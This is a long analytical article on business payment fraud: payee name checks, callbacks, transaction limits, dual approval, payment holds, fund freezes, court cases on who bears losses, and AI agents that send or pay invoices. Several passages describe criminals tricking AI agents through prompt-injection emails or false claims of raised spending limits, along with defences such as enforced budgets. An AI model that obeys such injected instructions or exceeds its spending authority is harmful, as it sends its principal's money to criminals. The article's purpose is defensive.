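The gap that let criminals switch banks has since narrowed. The Payment Systems Regulator's *Fraud prevention is key during International Fraud Awareness Week* says the name check now covers more than 99% of payments on Britain's main instant transfer system, with over two million checks a day. Losses from scams on that system later fell by about 21%, or £73 million a year, but Frontier Economics' *Payment scam policies reduce fraud and improve consumer protection* links that drop to an October 2024 rule requiring banks to reimburse victims. Frontier Economics' *Independent APP scams evaluation final report presentation* says its evaluation did not cover the name check.

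Dutch banks began offering a similar check in 2017, before British banks did, but there appear to be no independent figures comparing fraud before and after it was introduced.

In the EU, the requirement took effect on 9 October 2025, and 2,768 payment firms had joined the shared scheme by April 2026, according to the European Payments Council's *EPC Update on Payment Schemes and VOP* (2026). Early figures cover the number of checks and their results, but not the number of frauds. In France, 80% of about 180 million checks in the first month gave a full or partial match, and Natixis' *Verification of Payee* reports that the number of transfers hardly changed. Latvia's central bank processed 57.4 million checks in five months. In a survey it cites, half of the people who had noticed the check said it had helped to prevent a wrong transfer, though this could have been a typing error as easily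 as a fraud (Latvijas Banka's *Results from the first months of the Instant Verification Service*).

False mismatches are the main drawback. *Verification of Payee successfully implemented across Luxembourg's financial sector*, from the country's bankers' association (ABBL), gives the results as 60% matches, 19% close matches, 14% no match and 7% not possible. Suppose that one transfer in 10,000 is fraudulent and always produces "no match". At Luxembourg's rate, 10,000 transfers would produce 1,400 "no match" warnings, 1,399 of them false alarms.

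Trading names, shortened names and sub-accounts all cause mismatches, and the Euro Banking Association's *Verification of Payee* warns that frequent mismatches may lead people to ignore them. A company can avoid many of these with its regular suppliers if the clerk asks for the exact name on the account during the callback and saves it. A "no match" after a change of bank details then becomes a good reason to stop the payment.

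### Two hundred calls a year

Suppose the customer's firm makes 200 callbacks a year, each taking ten minutes of staff time at $60 an hour. The calls take about 33 hours and cost $2,000 a year. The average reported BEC loss is about $123,000, so the calls pay for themselves if they prevent one such loss in about 61 years.

Whether they do depends on how often the firm would otherwise be defrauded. Coalition's policyholders made funds-transfer fraud claims at a rate of 0.42% in 2025, with an average loss of $141,000, according to Risk & Insurance's *Cyber Claims Frequency Rises but Severity Falls as Businesses Improve Defensive Posture* (2026). At that rate, a company would expect one claim about every 240 years and an average loss of roughly $590 a year, much less than $2,000.

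But many of the companies behind the 0.42% rate already make callbacks, so the rate leaves out the frauds that those calls prevented. If all of them made calls on this scale, the calls would have to stop about 77% of the frauds that would otherwise succeed to break even. A firm with 200 requests to verify each year is also probably larger than Coalition's typical policyholder, and larger firms lose more. The average theft in At-Bay's data was $208,000 for companies with revenue under $25 million and $460,000 for those with revenue between $100 million and $500 million.

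The firm can make calling more worthwhile by calling only about changes of bank details and first payments to new suppliers. If that cuts the number of calls to 50 a year, the annual cost falls to $500, and preventing one average loss every 246 years would cover it.

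## How much do transaction limits, second approvals and delays reduce the loss?

Transaction limits, second approvals and delays mainly reduce the loss from a false instruction that gets past callbacks, signatures and name checks. Limits and delays don't show who sent an instruction. A $10,000 payment limit, for example, applies equally to the finance director, her AI agent and a thief who has taken over her account. A second approver often knows no more than the first about where the instruction came from.

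A transaction limit caps the value or number of payments that one instruction, user or agent can cause. Three kinds matter here:

- A per-payment limit caps each payment separately.
- A cumulative limit caps the total over a period, such as a day or a month.
- A new-payee limit caps payments to accounts that the company hasn't paid before.

Dual approval requires two people to release a payment. A hold delays a payment so that someone has time to check or cancel it.

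### The most a false instruction can cost

Suppose the customer's AI agent starts paying false invoices and nobody notices for a while. If no payment can exceed *L* and the agent makes *N* payments before someone stops it, the loss can't exceed *L* × *N*. If the company also caps the total at *C* per period, and the false payments run over *P* periods, the loss can't exceed *C* × *P*. Both ceilings apply at once, so:

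gross loss ≤ the smaller of (*L* × *N*) and (*C* × *P*)

An agent that makes 20 payments an hour for 48 hours makes 960 payments. With only a $10,000 per-payment limit, the company could lose $9.6 million. A $50,000 daily cap reduces that to $100,000.

A clerk making 20 payments a day would make only 40 in those two days, so the per-payment limit alone would keep the loss to $400,000. Replacing her with the agent makes the maximum loss under that limit 24 times as large but doesn't change the maximum under the daily cap. Cumulative caps therefore matter more for software than they did for people.

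The $100,000 figure assumes that the cap covers any 24-hour period. If the cap resets at midnight, a 48-hour period can include parts of three calendar days, which raises the maximum loss to $150,000. Slow detection raises it much further. A customer may not discover invoice fraud until the real supplier asks for payment, and a $50,000 daily cap allows $1.5 million in losses over 30 days. A company therefore needs a monthly cap as well.

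The FBI describes account takeovers in which criminals have made 50 or more simultaneous transfers to different accounts at several banks. With a limit of $10,000 per payment, 50 transfers could still move $500,000.

Invoice fraud usually involves far fewer payments. According to UK Finance's *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026), published by the British banks' trade association, invoice frauds on business accounts averaged 1.7 payments per case in 2025. Frauds that impersonated a chief executive averaged 1.3. The best limit for a runaway agent may therefore do nothing about the $48,000 invoice:

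| Limit, used alone | One false invoice for $48,000 | Agent making 20 false payments an hour for 48 hours |
|---|---|---|
| $10,000 per payment | Blocked, unless split into five | Up to $9.6 million |
| $50,000 in any 24 hours | Up to $48,000 | Up to $100,000 |
| $1,000 in any 24 hours to all new accounts together | Blocked, or $1,000 a day if split | Up to $2,000, if every account is new |

The new-payee limit reduces the loss most because the criminal needs the money sent to an account the customer hasn't used before. As with mandates, software must recognise payees by account number, not by name.

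An account also shouldn't stop counting as new just because a week has passed, since a criminal could collect one small payment, wait, and then send a large invoice. Lifting the limit only after a callback is safer, but genuine new suppliers then have to wait for the call before they get their first full payment.

These limits cap the loss only if a thief can't raise them, and a thief who controls the director's bank login may be able to. DBS, a Singapore bank, has a cooling-off period to guard against this. When someone adds a payee or raises a limit, the bank alerts the customer through contact details it already has and delays payments under the new settings until the period ends, according to Fintech News Singapore.

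### Keeping an agent within its budget

Like other rules for agents, a budget is safer if ordinary software between the agent and the bank enforces it than if it is only written in the agent's instructions. An attacker may get the model to exceed a limit in its instructions by claiming that the principal has raised it.

In an example from Blackburn and colleagues, a finance director lets an agent pay approved cloud-service suppliers up to $5,000 at a time and $25,000 a month. If people approve a payment outside those limits, the agent's budget for the next one doesn't increase.

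In this example, the per-payment limit alone would allow $4.8 million in payments over 48 hours at 20 payments an hour. The monthly cap reduces that to $25,000, or $50,000 if the two days span the end of a month.

A cap can fail when requests arrive together. Suppose the agent has $5,000 left for the month and submits two $4,000 payments at the same moment. A simple program might handle them like this:

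1. It checks the first payment, reads a remaining budget of $5,000 and accepts it.
2. Before recording that payment, it checks the second, also reads $5,000 and accepts it too.
3. Both payments go out, and the agent has spent $8,000.

People rarely submit two payments within a fraction of a second, but an agent can easily submit two or even ten. Ten $4,000 payments checked against the same $5,000 would cost $40,000. The bound derived above assumes that the cap holds, so it would not apply in this case.

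Blackburn and colleagues solve this by reserving the money before authorising the payment. The software checks the budget and deducts the amount in one indivisible step, so no other request can read the balance in between. The first request leaves $1,000 available, and the software refuses the second. If a payment is cancelled or its authorisation expires, the reserved amount becomes available again.

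When a larger payment needs human approval, the software reserves the money before asking the approvers, so that another payment can't use up the same budget while they decide.

The software must also handle payments whose outcome is unclear. If the connection to the bank drops after the software submits an instruction, it can't tell whether the bank paid. Paying again risks a double payment, and releasing the reservation risks overspending. Blackburn and colleagues require the software to ask the bank whether it paid before submitting anything new.

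The budget also has to cover every agent that works for the same principal. If the director's agent could create five helpers with $25,000 each, the monthly exposure would rise by $125,000. The example avoids this by forbidding the agent to delegate its spending authority. A company can easily test the reservation method by submitting hundreds of simultaneous requests and adding up the payments that get through.

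### Two approvers, one email thread

Many companies require a second person to approve large payments. In Blackburn and colleagues' example, the director can approve up to $100,000 but needs a colleague's approval above $25,000. Approval of a batch doesn't count unless it is tied to the individual payments in it.

There appears to be no field study comparing fraud losses at similar companies with and without dual approval. The case for dual approval is based instead on reasoning about how two approvers could both fail to stop a fraudulent payment.

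Suppose one approver misses 20% of false invoices. If a second approver also misses 20%, and her mistakes are independent of the first approver's, both will miss only 4% (0.2 × 0.2). But the second approver usually sees the same invoice, email thread and plausible explanation. If she misses 90% of the invoices that fooled the first approver, both will miss 18%, which is barely better than having one approver. She may also check less carefully because someone has already approved the payment.

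For example, a second approver who scrolled down to check the fake ServiceNow invoices of August 2026 would have found the same invented conversation that the first approver saw.

Two AI approvers can also be fooled by the same email. In Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian's experiments, the best emails written to deceive one model often worked unchanged on other companies' models. Those emails asked for replies, not payments, but the result is still a good reason not to multiply the models' error rates as though the errors were independent. Two copies of one model, reading the same thread with the same instructions, would probably share even more errors.

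A second approver adds much more if her information comes from outside the email thread. She could make the callback herself, or compare the account number with one the supplier gave by phone when the relationship began. An AI agent could compare it with past payments in records that email can't alter. The first approver can still read the thread to check whether the company ordered the goods.

Dual approval is more clearly useful against a thief who has stolen one person's bank login, or a dishonest employee acting alone, because the criminal doesn't control the second approver. This protection disappears if both approvers let the same AI agent operate their accounts, since anyone who misleads the agent gets both approvals. For the same reason, an agent that prepared a payment shouldn't also count as one of its approvers.

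The threshold for a second approval also needs to apply to the total of several payments. If a $25,000 threshold applies only to single payments, a criminal can ask for two payments of $24,000, and neither will need a second approval. Offering dual approval also matters to banks because a customer's refusal can affect who bears a later loss.

### What delays have achieved

Since 30 October 2024, British banks have been able to hold a suspicious sterling payment within the United Kingdom for up to four business days. According to the Financial Conduct Authority's *Guidance for firms that enables a risk-based approach to payments* (2024), the bank must establish reasonable grounds to suspect fraud by someone other than the payer by the end of the next business day. It must tell the payer about the delay and release the payment as soon as its enquiries show that it should.

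The regulator treats an unusual payment as a reason to ask questions, which may or may not lead to suspicion.

Those questions may not help much with the $48,000 invoice. If the bank asks the customer whether she meant to pay the new account, she will say yes, because she believes the supplier has changed banks. An AI agent answering for her might also say yes, based on the same email. The hold is more useful when the bank has information she lacks, such as another victim's report about the receiving account, or when the bank's question prompts her to phone the supplier.

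UK Finance's figures cover 2025, the first full year of the new rule. These are the losses on business accounts:

| Year | Invoice and mandate fraud | Chief executive fraud |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | £43.6 million | £3.9 million |
| 2021 | £36.8 million | £11.6 million |
| 2022 | £34.5 million | £12.9 million |
| 2023 | £35.0 million | £11.2 million |
| 2024 | £32.3 million | £11.1 million |
| 2025 | £28.0 million | £4.8 million |

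Losses to invoice fraud fell by £4.3 million in 2025, but they had already been falling by an average of £2.8 million a year. Losses to chief executive fraud more than halved after three fairly steady years, which looks more like a real change. But there were only 171 cases, and the number had been falling since 2023, when there were 382. A few large cases could account for much of the difference in losses.

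The figures are consistent with holds having helped, but they can't show how much, because other things changed at about the same time, including the extension of the payee name check and new rules on reimbursing victims. Larger companies can also agree with their banks to opt out of the hold rule, so it may not cover some of the businesses that make the largest payments.

Some fraud may also have moved to payments the rule doesn't cover. Losses on international payments that victims authorised rose by 40% in 2025, to £69.6 million. That total includes investment scams and other frauds on consumers, so it is weak evidence about invoice fraud.

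Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026) studied Britain's reimbursement rules and treated the rule on payment holds as outside its scope. It found that eight payment firms had introduced holds or pauses for high-risk payments. The firms couldn't supply comparable data on how many payments they held or how many of those were legitimate, so nobody can yet compare the benefit of the holds with the disruption they cause.

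The firms were most worried about business customers, for whom a delay can disrupt payroll, supply chains or a property purchase. One told Frontier Economics, "If you stop them from paying staff, they're not going to be very happy". Another said it held more payments at first, but then resolved cases faster and stopped fewer genuine payments.

For an ordinary invoice, a short delay costs little. If the supplier charges 8% annual interest on late payments, holding a $48,000 payment for four days costs about $42. A hold that reliably exposed false invoices would save more than it cost if more than one in about 1,140 held payments was false. In Britain, the bank must cover interest and late charges caused by the delay, but not wider losses such as a missed investment.

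Since 15 October 2025, Singapore's banks have applied a safeguard to accounts with at least S$50,000. According to the Association of Banks in Singapore, it takes effect when a payment would bring total withdrawals over the past 24 hours to more than half of the balance. The bank then rejects that payment and later ones, or holds them for 24 hours. If a thief sends S$10,000 payments within 24 hours from an account containing S$100,000, the first five go through and the bank rejects or holds the sixth.

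This protects better against someone emptying an account than against invoice fraud. A company with S$1 million in the bank could pay a false S$48,000 invoice without coming near the trigger.

OCBC's *Shared Responsibility Framework* explains that customers can't opt out of holds on suspicious transactions. Before the holds began, The Star's *Singapore banks to impose 24-hour cooling-off period on suspicious transactions* (2025) warned that legitimate transfers might also be delayed. Fintech News Singapore describes letters of complaint later sent to a newspaper, including one from a customer whose transfer to their own account at another bank was held.

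No before-and-after evaluation of the Singapore safeguard appears to exist. Police reported scam losses of nearly S$500 million for the first half of 2025, which gives an evaluation a starting point. It would need to count losses from emptied accounts separately from other scam losses, and also count the genuine payments that banks delayed.

A company can impose its own two-day hold on the first payment to any changed account. The hold only helps if someone uses the time to check the change. The company could phone the supplier or write to the postal address on file to say that it has received new bank details. If it only emails the supplier, a criminal who controls the mailbox can delete the message.

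A hold gives the director whose agent announced the wrong account a chance to notice the message in her sent mail and correct it before the customer pays.

### Freezing money that has already left

Once the customer has paid, the loss depends on whether a bank can freeze the money before the criminal moves it on. In the United States, the FBI's Recovery Asset Team coordinates this work through what it calls the Financial Fraud Kill Chain. For payments to American accounts, the FBI's *Domestic Financial Fraud Kill Chain (D-FFKC) Process* sets out roughly these steps:

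1. The victim asks its own bank to recall the payment and to issue a letter of indemnity, which protects the receiving bank if it returns the money.
2. The victim files a complaint with IC3, including full details of the payment and the receiving account.
3. If the case meets the team's criteria, the team sends those details to a named contact at the receiving bank and asks for a freeze.
4. The bank replies, and the team informs the local FBI office.

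If the criminal has already sent the money to another account and the team learns where, the team also asks the next bank to freeze it. For payments abroad, the team works with the Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network and FBI staff in other countries.

In 2025 the team handled 3,900 cases with $1.164 billion at stake and obtained freezes on $679 million, or 58%. Subtracting the domestic figures from the total gives the amount at stake in international cases:

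| Receiving account | Cases | At stake | Frozen | Share frozen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In the United States | 3,574 | $833 million | $507 million | 61% |
| Abroad | 326 | $331 million | $172 million | 52% |

A company that loses money to BEC shouldn't expect to recover 58% of it. The team's cases include tech support scams and account takeovers as well as BEC. The cases also had to meet the team's criteria, and they averaged about $298,000, compared with $123,000 for BEC complaints. In 2025, IC3 received more than six times as many BEC complaints as the team handled cases. Even if all the frozen money had belonged to BEC victims, it would have equalled only 22% of reported BEC losses. Victims may not get frozen money back, for instance if several of them paid into the same account.

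British recovery rates are less encouraging. Frontier Economics found that receiving firms returned 16% of the value of claims from consumers and very small businesses, and returned at least some money in 28% of cases. These claims were for payments through Britain's instant transfer system, where criminals face very little delay.

Victims with business accounts got back 38% of their losses to invoice fraud and 23% of their losses to chief executive fraud in 2025, according to UK Finance. Those shares include refunds from the victim's own bank, so the share recovered from criminals' accounts was probably lower.

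The FBI doesn't publish success rates by how quickly the victim reported, but speed matters because a freeze catches only the money still in the account. In August 2025, buyers closing on a home sent more than $449,000 to a criminal who had impersonated their attorneys. The attorneys contacted the receiving bank without success. After the buyers complained to IC3, the team requested a freeze, and the bank confirmed that it had the full amount on hold.

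Recovery through the courts takes much longer. According to the Justice Department, a workers' union in Massachusetts lost $6.4 million in January 2023 after receiving an email that falsely appeared to come from its investment manager. In March 2025, more than two years after the theft, the U.S. Attorney's Office (2025) announced a final forfeiture order for about $5.3 million, or 83% of the loss. A company that needed the money for wages might not have survived that wait.

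In the 2025 case of the Oregon city government, another victim's complaint had already led to a freeze. *United States Files Forfeiture Action to Recover $6.7 Million in Stolen Funds* (U.S. Attorney's Office, District of Oregon, 2025) identifies the city as Portland. Prosecutors allege that in February a scammer posed as an employee of a city contractor, got into a payment system and changed the contractor's bank details. A payment meant for the contractor then went to the new account.

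The Recovery Asset Team had asked the receiving bank to freeze this account after the Missouri home buyer's complaint. When the city's wire arrived, the receiving bank asked the city's bank whether the instructions were valid, and they were not.

The FBI writes that the city's bank was then able to recall the wire. Prosecutors write that the FBI seized $6,748,680 from the account under a warrant on 16 April. The recall request may have come before the seizure, but either way the money was still in the account.

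Portland was lucky that the criminals reused an account that a bank was already watching. A per-payment limit would have stopped the wire only if it was low enough to block the contractor's genuine payments too, and a second approver would have seen a familiar name and possibly an expected amount. The changed account number was the best warning available before the money left. Holding the first payment to that account until someone had called the contractor could have stopped the wire without help from the victim in Missouri.

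## Who bears the loss when the instruction was not genuine?

If no bank freezes the money in time, the victim must bear the loss or recover it from someone else. The law on who pays affects who has a reason to check instructions. A bank that must refund fraudulent payments will spend money on detecting them, and a customer who may have to pay the same invoice twice has a reason to phone the supplier first. Court judgments also describe in detail how controls failed and what judges thought the parties should have done.

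Who bears the loss depends largely on who gave the order to the bank. When a thief logs in and sends the payment, American law places the loss on the bank by default. In the $48,000 invoice fraud, the customer sends the payment herself, so her bank usually owes her nothing and the dispute is between her and the supplier.

### When a thief gives the bank the order

Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code, a model law that American states have adopted, governs business payments by wire and ACH. A separate federal law covers consumers' electronic payments. If a customer didn't authorise an order, Article 4A allocates the loss roughly like this:

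1. The bank bears the loss and must refund the customer with interest.
2. The loss moves to the customer if the two had agreed on a commercially reasonable security procedure and the bank followed it in good faith. The bank must also have followed any written instructions from the customer restricting which orders it could accept.
3. The loss moves back to the bank if the customer proves that the thief didn't get in through the customer's own staff, systems or information.

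The second rule makes the order "effective as the order of the customer, whether or not authorized" (Arizona Legislature, *47-4A202. Authorized and verified payment orders*). A correct login can therefore bind a company to a payment that nobody there intended. The third rule is little help to a company whose password leaked from its own computer.

Judges decide whether a procedure is commercially reasonable by considering the customer's wishes, the size and frequency of its usual payments, the alternatives the bank offered, and what similar banks and customers use. The procedure doesn't have to be the best available.

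In May 2009 thieves took $588,851 from Patco, a small construction company in Maine, over seven days. They had an employee's password and the answers to her security questions. According to the First Circuit's *Patco Constr. Co., Inc. v. People's United Bank* (2012), the bank's software gave the first fraudulent payment a risk score of 790 out of 1,000, while Patco's payments normally scored between 10 and 214. Nobody at the bank looked at the scores or phoned Patco. The company found out six days later, when it received a notice in the post about a returned payment. The bank blocked or recovered some of the money, leaving a loss of $345,444.

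The bank had also weakened its security. It used to ask security questions when a payment looked risky or exceeded $100,000, but in 2008 it lowered that threshold to $1. Patco's staff then had to type the answers for every payment, which gave any malware on their computers many more chances to record them. The court ruled that these failures together made the procedure commercially unreasonable. It left open what responsibilities Patco had, so the ruling didn't settle who would bear the loss.

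Choice Escrow, a Missouri company that held buyers' money until property sales closed, lost its case against its bank over a stolen $440,000. Choice had declined the bank's offers of daily transfer limits and dual approval. In November 2009, a Choice manager forwarded a warning about payment fraud and asked whether the bank could limit foreign wires. The bank said it couldn't and recommended dual approval again. The manager declined because one colleague was often alone in the office. Four months later, a thief used an employee's stolen login to send the money to Cyprus.

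In *Choice Escrow and Land Title, LLC v. BancorpSouth Bank* (2014), the Eighth Circuit counted dual approval as part of the bank's security procedure even though Choice had never used it. Article 4A allows this when a customer turns down a reasonable control and agrees in writing to be bound without it. The court noted that one employee could have entered a payment in the morning and another could have approved it in the afternoon. It also revived the bank's claim for its legal fees.

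The judges thought dual approval would work because two employees at one company are unlikely to fall for the same scam. They cited no comparison of fraud losses with and without it.

A bank can have a reasonable procedure and still lose in court for failing to act in good faith. A Michigan court sided with the customer in *Experi-Metal v. Comerica Bank* because the bank had approved fraudulent wires despite several warning signs, according to *Bank Might Bear Loss for Fraudulent Money Transfers Initiated From Its Website* on Eric Goldman's blog. Such signs have to be fairly strong. Choice pointed out that the false order said "invoice:equipment", an odd purchase for an escrow company, but the Eighth Circuit didn't expect staff to remember the business of each of 400,000 customers.

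### Warnings that nobody read

Studco, a metal fabricator in New York, lost $558,869 in almost the same way the customer could lose her $48,000. In October 2018 it received an email saying that Olympic Steel, its supplier for over nine years, had changed banks. Studco sent four payments to the new account, which belonged to Lesa Taylor, whom the criminals had also deceived. It then had to pay Olympic again.

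Studco sued the credit union that held Taylor's account. The credit union's software had flagged that the name on the payments didn't match hers, but it produced hundreds to thousands of warnings a day, and nobody read them. A trial judge ordered the credit union to repay Studco. The Fourth Circuit reversed that decision in *Studco Building Systems US, LLC v. 1st Advantage Federal Credit Union* (2025), holding that under Article 4A, the receiving bank may rely on the account number alone unless it actually knows that the name and number belong to different people. The Supreme Court declined to review the case in October 2025, as ABA Banking Journal's *U.S. Supreme Court declines to review Fourth Circuit ruling* (2025) reports.

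The Fourth Circuit reasoned that many mismatches, such as a missing middle initial, are harmless, and that reviewing each one would slow payments badly. It also said Studco could have avoided the loss, because the email came from olysteel.net instead of olysteel.com and an Ohio steel company had supposedly moved its account to a local credit union in Virginia.

The rule gives American receiving banks a reason to ignore their own mismatch warnings, because a bank that reads them may acquire the knowledge that makes it liable. European banks must offer a payee name check, which avoids this problem by telling the payer about a mismatch before the money leaves.

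AI may make "actual knowledge" harder to define. The Fourth Circuit quoted an earlier definition that requires someone to have "subjectively recognized" the fact. An automatic warning that nobody opened didn't meet that definition. It is unclear whether a bank would have actual knowledge of a mismatch if its AI agent had read the warning, judged it suspicious and taken no action.

### The supplier or the customer

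Once the banks are out of the case, a court has to decide whether the customer still owes the supplier. The simplest answer is yes, because the supplier delivered the goods and was never paid. Several American courts have instead asked which side could better have prevented the fraud.

Don Hinds Ford agreed to buy twenty Ford Explorers from Beau Townsend Ford, an Ohio dealership, for $736,225. A hacker who had got into the mailbox of a Beau Townsend sales manager wrote from the manager's real address to ask for a wire transfer, and set up rules that hid the buyer's replies. Don Hinds paid in three instalments because of its bank's daily limits. It emailed a confirmation each time, and the hacker acknowledged them all. A third dealer received similar instructions for six Explorers, became suspicious and contacted Beau Townsend.

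In *Beau Townsend Ford Lincoln v. Don Hinds Ford* (2018), the Sixth Circuit reversed a trial judge's order that the buyer, Don Hinds, pay again. It required a trial on how far each side was responsible. The seller might have secured its email better, and the buyer might have checked the instructions.

In practice, this test has often gone against the payer:

| Case | How the false instructions arrived | Who lost | Main reason |
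|---|---|---|---|
| *Arrow* (2015) | Seller's hijacked account | Payer | Didn't check conflicting instructions |
| *Bile* (2016) | Payee's lawyer's hijacked account | Payee | The lawyer knew of an earlier attempt and gave no warning |
| *Jetcrete* (2020) | After a hack of the seller's account | Payer | Didn't verify by phone |
| *Parmer* (2020) | False instructions for a settlement | Payer | Didn't verify suspicious instructions |
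| *Thomas* (2025) | Imitated address | Payer, at trial | Missed the different address |

National Law Review describes *Thomas*, a California dispute over a $475,000 settlement. The other four appear in the Ohio Court of Appeals' *Yangtze RR Fasteners Internatl. USA, Inc. v. Ohio Valley Trackwork, Inc* (2026). The buyer in *Yangtze* was in a harder position, because the false emails showed the seller's exact address and the seller had just asked for electronic payment. The trial judge therefore sided with the buyer.

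The appeal court reversed that decision in April 2026. The receiving account was in New Mexico, the seller was in Maryland, and the named beneficiary was a woman the buyer had never dealt with. The judges wrote that the buyer should "at a minimum" have called. They didn't decide whether Ohio should adopt the "best position" test, because the seller hadn't challenged it.

### Britain and the European Union

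In 2018 criminals persuaded Fiona Philipp to send £700,000 in two payments to accounts in the United Arab Emirates. Barclays phoned her before each payment, and she confirmed it. The UK Supreme Court held in *Philipp (Respondent) v Barclays Bank UK PLC (Appellant)* (2023) that the bank had no duty to refuse the payments, since she had clearly authorised them. The calls reached the right person, but she believed the criminals, and her answers became evidence against her claim. The court let her pursue a separate claim that Barclays was too slow in trying to recall the money.

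The judges left it to Parliament to decide whether banks should reimburse such victims. Since October 2024, British banks have had to refund consumers, very small businesses and small charities for many domestic payments that criminals tricked them into making, up to £85,000 per claim. The sending and receiving banks split the cost. A bank can refuse to refund a grossly negligent customer, unless that customer was vulnerable. Philipp's payments would not have qualified because they went abroad.

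A company with ten or more people that paid the $48,000 invoice would generally fall outside the rule, while a smaller one might recover all but a small excess. Frontier Economics' evaluation linked the policy to a fall of about a fifth in scam losses. That supports making banks pay for some fraud, but it provides little evidence about larger companies.

The EU's Council and Parliament reached a provisional agreement on new payment rules in November 2025. It requires banks to refund consumers deceived by criminals posing as their bank, and to cover losses when they lack adequate fraud prevention. The impersonation refund wouldn't cover the invoice, because the criminal posed as a supplier rather than the bank. The new rules include a transition period, so the older rules remained in force for payments in 2026.

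### What the insurance policy requires

If an insurer makes cover conditional on a callback, a company that skips the call can lose both the money and the cover. A record of the number dialled and the person who answered is also evidence for a claim.

Whether insurance covers the loss depends largely on how the policy defines the fraud. Some policies cover losses when a criminal impersonates the company to its bank, but not when a criminal deceives an employee into instructing the bank. Bennett Jones' *Cyber Security Loss due to Social Engineering Attack Covered Under Insurance Policy* describes two cases in which courts denied cover for that reason.

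American Tooling Center, a manufacturer, won coverage under a "computer fraud" clause after paying someone who posed as its Chinese supplier. In *American Tooling Center, Inc. v. Travelers Casualty & Surety Co.* (2018), the Sixth Circuit ruled that the fraud had directly caused the loss and that no exclusion applied. The company had already paid the real supplier about half of the debt, and payment of the rest depended on the insurance claim. The dispute was not about a callback condition, which would have given the insurer another ground for refusing the claim.

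An insurance policy written for human staff may not say whether a call made by an AI agent counts as a callback. A customer whose agent makes callbacks should get the insurer to agree in writing that they count.

### When the supplier's AI agent sent the message

None of the payment cases above involved an AI agent, so lawyers have to argue from older rules. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a 1999 model law that nearly every American state has adopted, defines an "electronic agent" as a program that acts without a person reviewing each action. Such programs can form contracts even if no person knew what the programs had agreed to. The Act attributes an electronic message to a person if it was that person's act, and evidence about a security procedure can help prove this.

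The drafters' commentary treats the program as its user's tool. One example is a computer that orders stock within limits its owner has set. The drafters foresaw that AI might make programs more autonomous and left courts to adapt the definition.

A related rule, apparent authority, binds a principal when someone reasonably relies on the principal's indication that an agent may act. In the UK Supreme Court's *Philipp v Barclays Bank UK PLC*, Lord Leggatt explains that giving a person a position that normally carries certain powers can count as such an indication. The rule fits email agents imperfectly. A customer who thinks the finance director wrote the message doesn't know that the director's agent exists, so the customer isn't relying on the agent's authority.

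The arguments differ according to what went wrong at the supplier:

| What happened | For holding the supplier responsible | Against |
|---|---|---|
| The agent exceeded its permission | The supplier's tool sent the message, and the customer couldn't see the limits | The customer could have called |
| A criminal deceived the agent | The supplier let the agent read strangers' mail and send its own | An outsider caused the message |
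| A criminal hijacked the account | Poor security may have made the criminal look authorised | The message wasn't the supplier's act |

The supplier's position is probably weakest when its agent simply made a mistake. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal held Air Canada responsible for its chatbot's wrong advice about fares and rejected the argument that the chatbot was responsible for itself. A California law in force since January 2026 prevents companies that develop or use AI from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. They can still raise other defences, including that the other side was at fault.

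The law is least settled when a criminal tricks an AI agent into sending a false instruction. The agent resembles an employee who believes a lie, and the employer may still be bound by what that employee does. But the situation also resembles a hijacked account, because the criminal chose the words. For a hijacked account, the Sixth Circuit suggested that a careless company might be liable for the impostor's actions, though it noted that Ohio courts have applied that doctrine inconsistently.

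Even if the message legally counts as the supplier's, the customer may lose because she didn't call to check it. She would be in a stronger position if she had phoned the number on file and the director's AI assistant had confirmed the wrong account. She also needs to prove what happened, but the supplier holds the agent's logs. In the *Yangtze* case, neither side could show how the criminal had sent the emails. The AI provider's terms may divide responsibility between the provider and the supplier, but they don't bind a customer who never agreed to them.

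### When the customer's AI agent made the payment

The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act doesn't cover payment orders under Article 4A, so different rules apply if the customer's own agent pays the criminal. If the agent stayed within its permission, the bank will argue that the customer authorised the payment. If the agent exceeded its permission but used the customer's valid login, the bank can rely on the agreed security procedure.

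She could try to move the loss back to the bank by proving that the criminal didn't get in through her systems. That will usually fail if the criminal hijacked her login. In a prompt injection attack, the criminal may have only sent an email that her agent read, without ever obtaining a password or touching the payment system. Whether that counts as gaining access through the customer is an open question.

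Under English law, a bank must make inquiries if it has reasonable grounds to believe that a customer's agent is defrauding the customer, because an agent has no authority to act dishonestly. An AI agent misled by a criminal serves the criminal's interests without being dishonest in the ordinary sense, and *Philipp* doesn't address that situation.

An American customer can reduce the uncertainty by instructing her bank in writing not to accept her agent's orders to pay new accounts. If the bank ignores the instruction, it can't shift the loss to her, provided it had a reasonable chance to act and the instruction didn't conflict with their agreement. The wording has to be clear, because when Choice Escrow asked its bank about limiting foreign wires, the court decided that asking didn't count as an instruction.
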